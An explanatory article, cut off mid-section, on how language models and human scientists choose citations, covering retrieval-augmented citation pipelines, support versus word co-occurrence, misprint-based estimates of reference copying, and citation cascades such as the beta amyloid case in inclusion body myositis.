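# Co-occurrence and support in the sources that language models cite

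## What it means to cite a source by association

A citation links a statement to a source where a reader can check it. Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, write by predicting one piece of text after another, and many now add citations. Some of these citations lead to pages that a search has just returned, while others come from the model's training alone.

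A source supports a sentence if a careful reader of the source alone would accept the sentence. A language model cites a source by association when it chooses the source because the words, names or papers involved often appear together, making it look like the usual one to cite, rather than because it supports the sentence. People also do this, for example when a researcher copies a reference from someone else's bibliography without opening the work. Support and association usually lead to the same source, so it is hard to tell which one explains a given citation.

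### From question to cited sentence

Language models are usually given sources through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches passages for a question and the model answers with those passages in its input. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez et al., 2020) introduced the name. Suppose someone asks an assistant whether ibuprofen interferes with a daily aspirin.

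The model first needs a search query. In the simplest setup, which Microsoft offers as web search without reasoning, the model submits the user's question unchanged and relies on the top-ranked results. A reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers, can search again based on those results. OpenAI's *Web search* documentation recommends using a reasoning model for questions that need several sources.

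The retriever then scores and ranks passages for the query. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of about 100 words, turned every chunk and every question into a list of numbers, and kept the few chunks whose numbers best matched those of the question. Larger pipelines sort the candidates again. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, describe one that they supplied to entrants in a shared exercise at TREC, a US government programme for testing search systems. Two retrievers each fetched 1,000 candidates, and rerankers, models that reorder a shortlist, narrowed the merged list to 100.

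The system then places the remaining passages in the model's context, the text available to the model while it writes. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, lets developers supply them through a tool that the model calls or directly in the user's message. For the experiments in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) wrote a minimal prompt of this kind. It states that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, in a line labelled as Document 1, and then asks a question about Uganda's capital. The prompt instructs the model to add [1] after anything it takes from the document and to answer without a citation if the document is irrelevant.

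The model then writes one token at a time, each a word or a fragment of a word. A citation marker such as [2] is also made of tokens, and at the end of a clause the model may start one or go straight to the full stop. In its plain form, this step doesn't require the model to compare the finished sentence with passage 2. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) point out in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, a survey of 134 papers, that a standard RAG system gives no references until its builders add a mechanism for them.

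That mechanism can also run after the model has finished writing. *C²-Cite* (2026) distinguishes models that write citation labels as they write the text from methods that trace the sources of a finished answer, for example by using the model's internal signals. Other systems finish the answer and then run a new search for pages that fit it.

Last, software turns the markers into clickable citations. OpenAI returns the address and title of each cited page, and where in the answer the citation begins and ends. Anthropic's *Citations* feature splits plain-text documents into sentences and returns the answer in blocks, which can each contain a claim and a list of citations to exact places in the documents.

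### Three points at which a source is chosen

Before a reader sees [2] after a sentence, the system has selected that source in three steps. The retriever selected it from everything it could have returned, then the model picked it from the passages in its context and attached it to that particular sentence.

In the ordinary pipeline, the retriever runs before the model writes the sentence that needs a citation, so it can match pages to the question but cannot select them for their support of that sentence. It does determine which pages are available to cite. If the pipeline keeps 100 pages and the only one that supports the eventual answer ranks 101st, the model cannot cite it.

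How a model picks which passages to cite is harder to observe. A model with dozens of passages in its context may cite three or four, and an outsider can see which ones it cited but not why.

A page that is relevant to a question can become a bad citation when it is attached to a sentence it does not support. Upadhyay and colleagues give an example from the TREC exercise, in which assessors grade a page's relevance to a question separately from its support for a particular sentence. One document covers college scholarships, racial integration and big business in sport. It received the top relevance grade, 4 on a scale from 0 to 4, for a question about the effects of sport on society. But it received "No Support" as the source for a sentence about COVID-19 disrupting training and sponsorship. It partially supports a sentence about the baseball player Jackie Robinson and the persistence of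 racial inequality, and it fully supports a general sentence on the many sides of sport's influence.

A model that cites without searching skips much of this process and relies only on its parametric memory, which is whatever it can produce from its trained weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Asked for a paper on ibuprofen and aspirin, it writes an author, a title and a year as it writes any other text, making each piece a likely continuation of what came before. Because no retriever has supplied a list of candidates, the model finds, picks and attaches the source all at once while writing the citation. It also has no text from the supposed source to consult. The result may be a ghost reference, which is a reference to a work that does not exist.

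Association can play a larger role when a model cites from memory, because names and titles that appear together in the training texts make each other more likely. Papers that other papers cite together (co-citation) may have the same effect. But a reference from memory is not necessarily associative, since a model's weights can also store what a paper found. A RAG model still has its parametric memory when it is given retrieved passages, so any sentence of its answer may come from memory or from the passages.

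### One sentence, three pages

An example makes the terms easier to distinguish. Suppose the assistant writes, "Ibuprofen weakens the effect of low-dose aspirin." Its search has returned three pages, invented for this example, and each contains one relevant sentence.

- The platelet page: "In volunteers who took ibuprofen first, a daily 81 mg aspirin no longer stopped platelets from clumping."
- The ulcer page: "Ibuprofen and aspirin both relieve pain, and both can cause stomach ulcers."
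- The swapped page: "Low-dose aspirin weakens the effect of ibuprofen."

Only the platelet page supports the assistant's sentence. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) describes a convenient test. We add "According to" and the name of the source to the front of the sentence, then consider whether an ordinary listener would agree with it. A listener would agree that "According to the platelet page, ibuprofen weakens the effect of low-dose aspirin", provided they know that 81 mg is a low dose and that aspirin's effect here is on platelets. They would not agree if the sentence named the ulcer page or the swapped page instead.

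A source may support a statement that the reader has to infer from it. In an example from Rashkin and colleagues, a paragraph gives George Harrison's date of birth, February 1943, and the release date of his first solo album, November 1968. The paragraph supports the statement that Harrison was 25 when the album came out, although the reader has to calculate his age. The test also doesn't require the source to be true. If nobody had ever given those volunteers ibuprofen, the platelet page would still support the sentence, even though the sentence might be false.

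Topical relevance is a much weaker standard. A page meets it if it is about the same subject as the sentence, as all three pages are. People who evaluate search systems make a similar distinction. In *Assessing the Downstream Utility of Evidence-Aware Retrieval in RAG*, Ghosh, Mukhopadhyay and Chatterjee (2026) call a passage answer-supporting when it contains evidence that contributes directly to answering the question, as opposed to merely discussing the topic. Because they judge passages against the user's question, a passage can be answer-supporting and still not support the particular sentence that carries the marker.

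Co-occurrence means that two items (words, names, papers) appear together in the same texts more often than chance would produce. Suppose that "ibuprofen" and "aspirin" each appear on one page in a hundred. If the words were unrelated, about one page in 10,000 would contain both. If 20 pages in 10,000 contain both, the words co-occur twenty times as often as chance predicts. A system that follows such patterns will favour a page where the words of the sentence appear together. Here it will strongly favour the swapped page, which contains all seven words of the assistant's sentence, over the platelet page, which contains two.

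### Correct citations and faithful ones

A citation is correct if the cited source supports the sentence it is attached to, which anyone who can read both can judge. It is faithful if the model used that source to produce the sentence. Anthropic's documentation touches on correctness when it describes citations that "support the claim", and OpenAI's touches on faithfulness when it describes marking the places where sources "were used".

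Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, argue for treating correctness and faithfulness separately, but their formal definition does not fully separate them. Under it, a citation is faithful only if the model retrieved the cited document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally influenced the statement. An incorrect citation therefore cannot be faithful, yet their own illustration includes a citation to a document that the model used but that lacks the statement. It seems better to define faithfulness as causal influence alone, which allows all four combinations of correct or incorrect with faithful or unfaithful.

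The assistant may take the finding from the platelet page and cite that page, which is correct and faithful. It may instead produce the sentence from its weights and cite the platelet page, which happens to agree. That citation is correct but unfaithful. Van Dort and Heuss describe such a case, in which a medical system recalls a drug interaction from training and adds a document that confirms it. The assistant may also reverse the two drugs when it restates the swapped page, then cite that page. That citation is incorrect but faithful, because the sentence came from the page. Or it may produce the sentence from its weights and cite the ulcer page because both drug names appear there, which is incorrect and unfaithful.

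In the two correct cases, the reader sees the same sentence with the same marker. Telling them apart requires an experiment or a look inside the model. One check that Wallat and colleagues propose is to change the relevant information in the cited document. If the citation was faithful, the statement should change too, unless the model arrives at it another way, such as from a different document or its own memory.

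A citation can be unfaithful without being associative. A model could write a sentence from memory, which rules out faithfulness, and then cite the one page that supports it over pages that share more words with the sentence. Writing first and then finding a source that looks as if it fits is called post-rationalization. In this case, the model would have chosen the page because it supports the sentence, even though the page contributed nothing to what the model wrote. Whether a model follows support or association depends on what makes it choose one page over another, which neither correctness nor faithfulness alone can establish.

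### Telling support from association

Counting correct citations is a poor test for citation by association, because co-occurrence is usually good evidence of relevance. Turney and Pantel (2010), in *From Frequency to Meaning*, a survey of methods that derive meaning from word counts, explain that a document's topic influences which words its author uses. A page that keeps using the words of a query is therefore probably about the subject of the query. Early search systems treated a document as a bag of words, recording how often each word appears but not the order, and Turney and Pantel remark on how well search works despite this crudeness. Such a system would treat the assistant's sentence and the sentence on the swapped page as identical.

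But swapped pages are rare. If the page that shares the most words with a sentence is also the supporting page for 90 out of 100 sentences, a model that only matches words will cite correctly 90 times, while one that always finds the supporting page will do so 100 times. Only the other ten cases distinguish the two models, and an ordinary sample of questions may contain hardly any of them.

Researchers who study language models have dealt with this problem before by constructing the rare cases. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tested whether models that judge if one sentence implies another were relying on shared words. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies that the actor paid the judge, but "The actor was paid by the judge" does not, even though it has the same words. McCoy and colleagues used templates to generate thousands of pairs of each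 kind, so that a model relying on shared words would fail on the half where the first sentence doesn't imply the second.

The same method applies to citations. A researcher can hold the assistant's sentence fixed, put the pages in view in random order, change one thing at a time, and record which page the citation marker points to.

| What the experimenter does | Expected if support decides | Expected if association decides |
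|---|---|---|
| Shows the platelet page beside the swapped page | The marker goes to the platelet page | The marker goes to the swapped page |
| Rewrites the platelet page in other words with the same meaning | The marker stays | The marker tends to leave as shared words and names disappear |
| Changes "no longer stopped" to "still stopped" on the platelet page | The marker leaves | The marker stays |
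| Takes the platelet page away | No marker appears | The marker moves to whichever page matches best |

These are pure types, and a real system will probably fall between them, so the useful measure is how far the rates move over many sentences. A system may also choose differently at different stages. For example, a retriever can rank passages by shared words and pass them to a model that picks and attaches them by support. An experiment on the whole pipeline would blur the two stages, so it helps to test the retriever on its rankings alone and the model on a fixed set of passages.

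The model may also put a marker on the swapped page because it compared meanings but confused which drug affects the other. The citation would be just as wrong, but the cause would be misreading rather than association. One way to separate the two is to include a page that contains the words but makes no claim, such as a pharmacy's price list with ibuprofen and low-dose aspirin on adjacent lines. Such a page has no claim to misread, so a marker there is much harder to explain as a misreading. Page length, position in the list of sources and the publisher's name may also attract citations, so the experimenter has to keep them constant or shuffle them.

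Outsiders can seldom make such changes with a commercial assistant that searches the live web. They can measure how often cited pages fail to support their sentences, but that rate alone does not show whether association, misreading or something else caused the failures.

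## Copied misprints in references to one physics paper

A misprint in a reference can show that its writer copied it from someone else's bibliography, while a correct reference looks the same whether it came from there or from the original paper. In *Read before you cite!* (2002), Mikhail Simkin and Vwani Roychowdhury, two electrical engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles, used misprints to estimate how many scientists consult the papers they cite. Their main example was a famous 1973 physics paper by J. M. Kosterlitz and D. J. Thouless, which begins on page 1181 of volume 6 of the *Journal of Physics C*.

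By late 2002 the ISI citation database, which records the reference lists of journal articles, held about 4,300 citations of this paper. In 196 of them the volume, page or year was wrong. Only 45 of these errors were distinct, and one wrong page number appeared 78 times.

Simkin and Roychowdhury argue that people would almost never repeat each other's misprints by accident. They first put the chance of two people making the same one-digit error in a four-digit page number at one in 10,000. This is too low, because changing one digit of 1181 can produce only 36 wrong numbers (nine wrong digits in each of four places). Their longer paper, *Stochastic modeling of citation slips* (2005), has a more realistic calculation. About two-thirds of the distinct misprints were simple slips, such as a wrong digit, a missing digit or two swapped digits, and a typical reference allows more than fifty of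 these. If each had a one in fifty chance, a given misprint would turn up about four times among the 196 misprinted references, but one turned up 78 times. Copying explains the excess. One person mistypes the reference, and others take it from that person's list or from a list that already repeats the error.

### From misprints to a share of citers

The simplest estimate divides the number of distinct misprints, D, by the total number of misprints, T. Each of the 45 versions needs someone to have made it first, and the other 151 citers repeated an error that was already in print. If we give the 45 the benefit of the doubt and assume that they consulted the original, the share of citers who did so is

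R = D/T = 45/196 = 0.23.

This covers only the citers with a misprint, fewer than 5% of the total, and some of the 45 may have made their error while copying. Simkin and Roychowdhury therefore built a model of all the citers. In the model, each new citer finds the Kosterlitz–Thouless paper in the reference list of a paper that already cites it. The citer consults the original with probability R, and otherwise copies the reference from that list. Either way, the citer introduces a new misprint with probability M.

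Suppose that N citations exist so far. The next one can be wrong because the citer makes a new misprint, which has probability M. It can also be wrong because the citer copies (1 − R), adds no new error (1 − M), and happens to copy a reference that is already wrong (T/N). Once the share of misprinted citations has settled down, the next citation is as likely to be wrong as the average earlier one, so

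T/N = M + (1 − R)(1 − M)(T/N).

Each new misprint adds one to the distinct versions, so D = NM on average, and M is about 45/4,300, or 1%. Replacing M with D/N and solving for R gives

R = (D/T) × (N − T)/(N − D) = (45/196) × (4,104/4,255) = 0.22.

The correction is small because misprints are rare. *An introduction to the theory of citing* (Simkin and Roychowdhury, 2006), a popular account, explains why the crude ratio is so close to the corrected one. People who copy a reference don't know whether it is wrong, so they should copy misprinted and correct references equally often. The average misprint led to about 3.4 copies (151/45). If each reference taken from the original also led to 3.4 copies, one citation in 4.4 came from the original, which is again 0.23.

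The assumption that the share of misprints has settled is doubtful, since every citation history begins without any. Simkin and Roychowdhury also solved the model from a single correct citation onwards, which gives

T/N = (M/x)(1 − 1/N^x), where x = R + M − MR.

With the same numbers, R is about 0.17. It is lower because early citers had few misprints to copy, so reaching 196 misprints requires more copying. At R = 0.17, the share of citations with misprints would eventually settle at about 250 in 4,300, a level the paper's citations had not yet reached.

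The 2005 study applied the method to twelve well-known papers, including this one. The simple ratio ranged from 0.12 to 0.58 across the papers and was 0.27 for all 914 misprints combined. Simkin and Roychowdhury then ran the model many times with different values of R and compared the results with the real counts. Assuming one value for all twelve papers, they found that R was most likely around 0.2 and had a 95% probability of being below 0.34. They therefore concluded that scientists copy about 70–90% of citations from other papers' reference lists.

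That range comes from famous papers, since only they collect enough misprints to analyse. R is also only the chance that someone who found a paper in another reference list consulted it, and people are more likely to find an obscure paper directly than a famous one. If a paper has ten citations and R is 0.2, the model implies that about four of the ten citers consulted it. For *Physical Review D*, a physics journal, Simkin and Roychowdhury estimate that on average about one in three citers consulted the paper they cited.

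### Whether the citers made the errors

Within days of the first press reports, Johannes Stegmann (2002) posted a mailing-list message, also titled *Read before you cite!*, that questioned the data. Stegmann, who worked at a Berlin medical library, identified the misprint that appeared 78 times as page 118 instead of 1181. Stegmann looked up five of the citing articles and found that three had printed the page correctly, so in those cases the database had introduced the error.

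Simkin and Roychowdhury later checked 88 recorded misprints against the articles and found that 16 (18%) were correct in print. They considered this error rate tolerable. But database errors distort the estimate more if they cluster on one wrong number, as Stegmann's three did. It is implausible that independent typists would make one particular misprint with probability 0.4, but a database that repeatedly drops the last digit could. If all 78 occurrences of that misprint were database errors, T would fall to 118 and D to 44, and the simple ratio would rise to 0.37. Even then, most of the remaining misprints would be repeats.

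Some authors also repeat their own mistakes. Simkin and Roychowdhury found that allowing for misprints shared by papers with a common author raises the simple estimate for the Kosterlitz–Thouless paper from 0.23 to 0.29. Liang and Zhong's *Dissemination network of referencing errors* (2023) examines references that give both the wrong volume and the wrong first page for a 1951 biochemistry paper, a combination that is harder to repeat by chance. In an extreme case, thirteen papers published between 1999 and 2007 made the same error, and all had an author in common. In eight of the ten largest groups of identical errors, however, at least one paper cited another in the group, which suggests that authors do copy from papers they cite.

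### Whether the copyists had read the paper

Someone who copies a reference may still have read the paper. *Sloppy Science*, a post on the blog of Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, calls it a fallacy to assume otherwise. The writer says they often read a paper one day and look up its bibliographic details elsewhere on another.

Simkin and Roychowdhury had anticipated this objection. They argue that before the internet, copying a reference took about as much effort as typing it from the original, so someone who had the paper had little reason to copy. They also argue that someone who used a misprinted reference to find the paper would probably have noticed the mistake. The second argument is better, but neither accounts for a person who read the paper in a library months ago and no longer has it when compiling the bibliography. In their later papers, they appeal to Occam's razor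 and say the most natural assumption is that a copyist did not read the paper, but they concede that they cannot prove it.

Their definition of a reader includes anyone who consulted a trusted source, either the original or a well-used database, when putting together the references. A physicist who studied the Kosterlitz–Thouless paper for a month and then copied the reference from a colleague would count as a non-reader, but one who took the details from a database without opening the paper would count as a reader. R therefore measures how people obtained the reference, and the share who had read the paper could be higher or lower than R. According to *How Many Cited Papers are Not Read by Citing Authors?* (2003), a newsletter item from the US Office of Research Integrity, a physicist who had studied citation statistics thought 20% was too low and put the share who read the original at 50%.

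In *A Probe into Causes of Non-citation Based on Survey Data* (2015), 22 surveyed authors, or 11%, said that they copy references from other papers' reference lists without reading the works cited. This figure does not directly contradict the misprint estimate, because it is a share of people rather than of citations, and some people may not want to admit the habit.

Even a perfect count of readers would not show whether the Kosterlitz–Thouless paper supports the sentences that cite it. The misprint analysis covers only volumes, pages and years, not the citing sentences. Copying a reference removes one chance to notice a mismatch, but the reference may still support its new sentence if the earlier author chose it carefully. Someone who has read a paper can also misstate it.

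Errors in quoted text occasionally reveal copying too. Simkin and Roychowdhury describe a 1995 study in which Hoerman and Nowicke examined a passage from the philosopher Ortega that two sociologists had misquoted in three places. Seven later papers cited the sociologists and quoted the passage, and six of them repeated all three errors. Hoerman and Nowicke found that the quotation's meaning had changed in the process.

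The misprint result has lost a qualification in later citations. *sciwrite-lint* (2026), a paper about software for checking scientific manuscripts, reports that 70–90% of citations are copied "without reading the original" and credits the finding to *Read before you cite!*. The range actually comes from the 2005 paper, which says that copying a citation cannot be proved to mean not reading the original. *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* (2025) cites the 2005 paper only for the claim that the references were copied, which that paper supports as an estimate.

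### How copying can make papers famous

If scientists copy references, a paper that already appears in many reference lists is more likely to be copied into another. In *Copied citations create renowned papers?* (2003), Simkin and Roychowdhury asked whether this alone could explain why a few papers become so highly cited. In their model, a scientist writing a paper cites a few earlier papers and copies some of their references, choosing both at random, regardless of quality.

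Simkin and Roychowdhury compared the model with citations of papers published in *Physical Review D* between 1975 and 1994. Their first version used about 24,000 papers, but 5,735 of these turned out to be misprinted references that the dataset listed as separate papers. In *Theory of citing* (2011), they removed the misprints and fitted the model again. The remaining 18,560 papers averaged about 18 citations each, and 44 had at least 500. If every citation were equally likely to go to any paper, a given paper's chance of reaching 500 would be about one in 10^500.

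The copying model fits the data well when each scientist picks five papers and copies each of their references with probability 0.14. A paper with K citations then gains new ones at a rate proportional to 1 + 0.14K. The 1 represents scientists who pick the paper directly, and 0.14K represents those who copy it from the reference lists of the K papers that cite it. A paper with 100 citations gains new ones 15 times as fast as a paper with none. In the model, about one paper in 420 gets more than 500 citations. That is 44 papers, the same as the real number.

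This shows that copying could produce such inequality, but not that it did. Simkin and Roychowdhury chose the two settings to fit the data, and the model wrongly makes the oldest papers the most cited and predicts too little inequality among papers of the same age. They corrected both problems in *A mathematical theory of citing* (2005) by having the model's scientists start from recent papers.

Random copying does not explain why some scientists write highly cited papers again and again. Simkin (2021), in *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*, addresses this with a model in which scientists are more likely to copy references to authors who already have many citations. The model reproduces much of the pattern without assuming that some scientists are more talented. But Simkin also reports that 6 of the 22 winners of the Abel Prize, a leading award in mathematics, were among the most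 cited 0.93% of mathematicians, and accepts that this could not have happened if citing were completely random.

Other researchers have estimated that fewer references come through other papers' lists. Peterson, Pressé and Dill (2010), in *Nonuniversal power law scaling in the probability distribution of scientific citations*, fitted a model in which authors find papers either directly or through a reference list. For papers published in 1981, they estimated that about 45% of citations came through lists, and that this route overtook direct discovery once a paper had about 21 citations. Golosovsky and Solomon (2014), in *Uncovering the dynamics of citations of scientific papers*, estimated the share at about 65% for physics.

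Both estimates are compatible with careful citing. In Golosovsky and Solomon's account, an author finds a reference in another paper's list, reads it and then decides whether to cite it. They also point out that the same pattern would appear if authors found every reference independently, because recent papers on a subject tend to cite the same older classics. Citation counts are weaker evidence of copying than misprints, because a paper's relevance can explain why two authors both cite it but not why both give the same wrong page number.

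## A citation cascade about a protein in muscle disease

In a citation cascade, a claim gains authority because papers cite one another for it, though few add evidence. Greenberg (2009) traced one in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* by reading the citing sentences.

Many researchers believed that muscle fibres produce beta amyloid in patients with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, and that the beta amyloid injures the fibres. Beta amyloid is a protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. At least 200 journal articles had presented the claim as likely or as fact.

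Greenberg, a neurologist at Harvard Medical School, searched PubMed, an index of medical literature, for English-language papers that might mention muscle disease together with beta amyloid or the molecules it comes from. Of the 766 papers he found, 242 discussed these molecules in inclusion body myositis. He collected every statement on whether the molecules are abnormally present in patients' muscle fibres, and the references attached to each. He separated papers with experimental data on the question from reviews and from experiments on animals or cultured cells. A colleague checked 17% of the papers, including all those with data. The resulting citation network contained 675 citations, of which 636 supported the claim that the molecules are abnormally present, 18 were neutral and 21 were critical.

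### Four papers that carried the authority

To find the most authoritative papers, Greenberg used a method also used to rank web pages. A paper scores highly if it receives citations from papers that cite many other high-scoring papers. The calculation uses only the pattern of citations, not the papers' content. All of the top ten papers endorsed the claim, but only four had data on patients' muscle. Five described animal or cell experiments, and one was a review.

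The four data papers came from a single laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. They gave no figures for how many fibres were affected, and their reagents could not reliably distinguish beta amyloid from the larger protein it comes from.

Six other papers contained data that weakened or contradicted the claim. Three independent laboratories examined a total of 35 patients and found no affected fibres in 28 of them and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres. Two more of the six papers came from the same laboratory as the four leading papers. One of these reported that immune cells invading the muscle produce beta amyloid in this and other inflammatory muscle diseases, which would explain the protein's presence even if the muscle fibres did not make it.

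These ten data papers received 214 citations, 94% of which went to the four supportive ones. That is about 50 citations for each supportive paper and two for each critical one. Greenberg calls this citation bias, which he defines as a statistically significant difference in how many citations the papers with primary data receive. The bias seems to have been against the results rather than the people, since one laboratory produced papers on both sides. That laboratory never cited its own finding about immune cells, though it cited other data papers on beta amyloid 104 times.

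Greenberg found no paper that criticised or refuted the critical data. Authors might reasonably ignore a paper with poor methods, but researchers who had read those results and rejected them would probably have explained why at least once. He also simulated a network in which supportive statements cited the critical papers available at the time, and five of the six neglected papers became authorities. The simulation adds little evidence beyond the citation counts, because the method bases authority on citations and the simulation added citations to those papers.

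Each of the four papers supports the claim that beta amyloid accumulates in patients' muscle fibres, so a reader who checked the references one at a time would have missed the bias. To notice it, the reader would have had to know about the other six papers.

### How reviews amplified the claim

Greenberg uses "amplification" for the growth of a belief through citations to papers that have no data on it. He measures it by counting citation paths, which are chains of citations linking one paper to another. If a review cites four data papers and 30 later papers cite the review, those 34 citations create 120 two-step paths from a later paper to a data paper, without anyone doing another experiment.

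Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold, to 636, while supportive paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553. Critical paths reached 28. Four reviews by one research group lay on 95% of all paths, compared with 8% for four other papers chosen at random.

The path counts look more dramatic than they should because the number of paths multiplies with every layer of citation, and any popular review will lie on many of them. The reviews' position still matters because a newcomer is likely to start with a review and, according to Greenberg, no review mentioned the critical data.

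The animal and cell experiments added circular support. Researchers made mice or cultured cells overproduce the precursor of beta amyloid and presented them as models of the disease. To justify these models, 17 papers cited the patient data 32 times, and 31 of those citations were to the four supportive papers. Other researchers could then cite the models as support for the claim, although the models provided no evidence that patients' muscle contains the protein.

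### How a hypothesis became a fact

Greenberg uses "invention" for several ways in which citations make a claim look like a fact when the cited papers do not establish it. One example is the claim that beta amyloid accumulates before the muscle shows other abnormalities. He found this claim in 27 papers, with 37 citations given as support. Nine of those citations led to papers that contained nothing about the order of events.

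Other citations presented suggestions as findings. One paper stated that deposits of beta amyloid come before the holes that form in diseased fibres, but the paper it cited had said only that the deposits "may represent early changes". Seven papers also cited abstracts as if they were full, peer-reviewed articles, 17 times in all.

Authors sometimes reversed the implication of a result. One laboratory found neither beta amyloid nor its precursor in three of five patients, and found the precursor in only a "few fibres" in the other two. Three later papers cited this result as confirmation of the claim. Greenberg acknowledges that the word "confirmed" is open to interpretation, but the three citations led to 7,848 supportive paths over the next ten years.

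A careful reader could catch these errors by opening the cited paper, but they seem to have mattered less than selective citing. Greenberg counts nine citations to papers that did not address the claim and a few that distorted their source, compared with about 200 citations to the four favoured papers.

Greenberg also requested 27 grant proposals funded by the US National Institutes of Health. Of the nine he received, eight contained citation bias or invention. One proposal justified its focus on beta amyloid by stating that the protein's precursor accumulates early, but the two papers it cited had called this only a hypothesis or a likelihood.

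Greenberg did not test whether beta amyloid injures muscle, and the claim could be true despite the way it spread. His results also depend on how he read several hundred statements, which others might classify differently.

### When a claim and its reference keep appearing together

Suppose a researcher in 2005 is writing the introduction to a paper on inclusion body myositis. Four recent reviews state that beta amyloid accumulates in the muscle fibres, and all cite the same few references, so the claim looks like common knowledge and the references look standard. The researcher repeats both, perhaps copying the references without opening the papers, as many who cited the Kosterlitz–Thouless paper apparently did. The next author then finds the claim and its references together in five papers instead of four.

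All five repetitions lead back to the same laboratory, although each looks like another expert's judgement. The reference also makes the statement look checked. *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles* (Mogull, 2017) quotes a warning from Franz Ingelfinger, a former editor of *The New England Journal of Medicine*, that reference numbers may be mere "trappings of credibility". *Significance and implications of accurate and proper citations in clinical research studies* (Ngatuvai, Autrey and colleagues, 2021) mentions a survey in which only 4% of published scientists regularly checked the citations in articles they read.

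Greenberg suggests that the network may be an information cascade, in which people see an advantage in accepting the prevailing view over their private knowledge. A researcher who agrees with the accepted hypothesis may find it easier to publish and win grants. But many authors may never have heard of the critical data, and citations alone don't show which authors knew about it and kept quiet. Researchers also have little reason to return to their own negative results.

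Sound claims also spread by repetition, as Greenberg acknowledges. Authors often trust an expert's summary, and the expert is often right. Frequent pairing of a claim with a reference is therefore weak evidence that the reference supports the claim, unless some of the people who repeated the claim checked the reference.

### Lung surgery and an irrelevant lecture

In *Clinical reports of pulmonary metastasectomy for colorectal cancer*, Fiorentino, Vasilakis and Treasure (2011) applied the same approach to studies of an operation that removes secondary tumours from the lungs of people with bowel cancer. They started with 51 studies of patients who had the operation, none of which compared them with similar patients who had not. These studies and the works they cited formed a network of 344 publications and 972 citations.

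Fourteen of the 51 studies cited a 1944 lecture by the surgeon Alfred Blalock, some of them as the origin of the operation. Blalock had described removing an entire lung to show that it was possible, and the patient's secondary tumour was incidental. He said nothing about whether the operation controlled the cancer. Fiorentino and colleagues point out that a literature search for the operation would not find this lecture, so the citation probably passed from one paper to another. They suspect that Blalock's later fame as a heart surgeon added to its appeal. Only two of the 51 studies cited Torkel Åberg, who had questioned the operation's benefit in 1980 and 1997 in publications with the operation's name in their titles.

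This network has no statistical test of bias, and one of its makers already doubted the operation. Treasure (2014) argues in *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* that surgeons choose patients whose cancer is progressing slowly, many of whom would survive for years without the operation.

British guidance from 2004 stated that surgery could raise five-year survival from close to zero to over 30%, but the source it cited had no information about lung surgery. A randomised trial later provided the missing comparison. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy in Colorectal Cancer* (Milosevic, Edwards and colleagues, 2020) reports that about 30% of patients assigned to no surgery survived for five years, compared with 36% of those assigned to surgery. Median survival was 3.8 years without surgery and 3.5 years with it. Recruitment was poor and the trial stopped early with only 93 patients, so it cannot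 rule out a worthwhile benefit, but it contradicts the assumption that almost nobody in this selected group would survive five years without the operation.

### Networks where the bias was weaker

In the literature on bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, authors favoured positive results much less strongly. Urlings, Duyx and colleagues (2019), in *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects of bisphenol A*, identified 169 papers and counted 12,432 cases in which one could have cited another that was already available. Authors made 808 of these possible citations. Papers that concluded that bisphenol A is harmful received 7% of their possible citations, compared with 4% for papers that concluded otherwise. The imbalance remained after adjustment for study design. Authors were also about five times as likely to cite their own work as other people's, although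 self-citation can simply mean that a team is building on its earlier research.

The same team found less convincing evidence of bias on two other topics. *Selective citation in the literature on swimming in chlorinated water* (Duyx, Urlings and colleagues, 2017) covers a network of 36 papers on whether indoor pools cause childhood asthma. Papers that concluded they do received 42% of their possible citations, compared with 32% for papers that concluded they do not, but the difference was not robust. *Determinants of citation in the literature on diesel exhaust exposure* (Duyx, Urlings and colleagues, 2020) reports that, after adjusting for study quality, the odds of a citation were 1.3 times as high for papers that supported a link between diesel exhaust and lung cancer (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 1.7). Better methods seemed to attract citations more than the conclusion did.

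A trade body for chemical companies paid for this research, according to Cefic-LRI's *Q3-UMA* project page. The bisphenol A result is convenient for the industry, since it implies that researchers give too much attention to evidence of harm. But the team published its protocol before collecting the data, and its results for diesel and swimming pools were less convenient.

*Citation bias and other determinants of citation in biomedical research* (2021) reports evidence of bias in four of the six networks it compares. Urlings and colleagues also cite a review of 52 earlier studies, of which 29 found citation bias, 12 had mixed results and 11 found none. Gøtzsche complains in *Citation bias* that the review missed his 1987 paper on the subject, even though three of the studies it included had cited him. Citation bias is common, but the 94% in the beta amyloid network is not typical.

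### Critics cited in support of what they criticise

Letrud and Hernes (2019), in *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking*, studied a more direct failure of support. They chose three articles that criticise the Hawthorne effect, the idea that people change their behaviour when they know someone is watching them. The idea comes from studies at an American factory in the 1920s and 1930s. One of the articles reports a reanalysis of data from the factory, which found "slender or no evidence" of the effect.

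Of 613 articles citing these critics, 468 treated the effect as real, 105 were neutral and only 40 rejected it. Of the 468, 404 cited the critic as if the critic agreed. Many authors apparently cited the critics just because they had written about the subject.

Letrud and Hernes reached the figure of 404 partly by classifying articles generously. Most of the affirming articles mentioned a critic only while discussing how to avoid the effect, which they counted as implied support. They also note that readers convinced by the critics may have stopped mentioning the effect, and so would not be counted. The results therefore show how later articles use the critics' work, but they don't measure how many readers it persuaded.

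### How often medical papers misstate their sources

These networks are not a random sample of medical claims. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) gives a broader estimate by combining 46 studies that checked about 32,000 statements against the works cited for them. The review calls each statement a quotation, even if it paraphrases the source.

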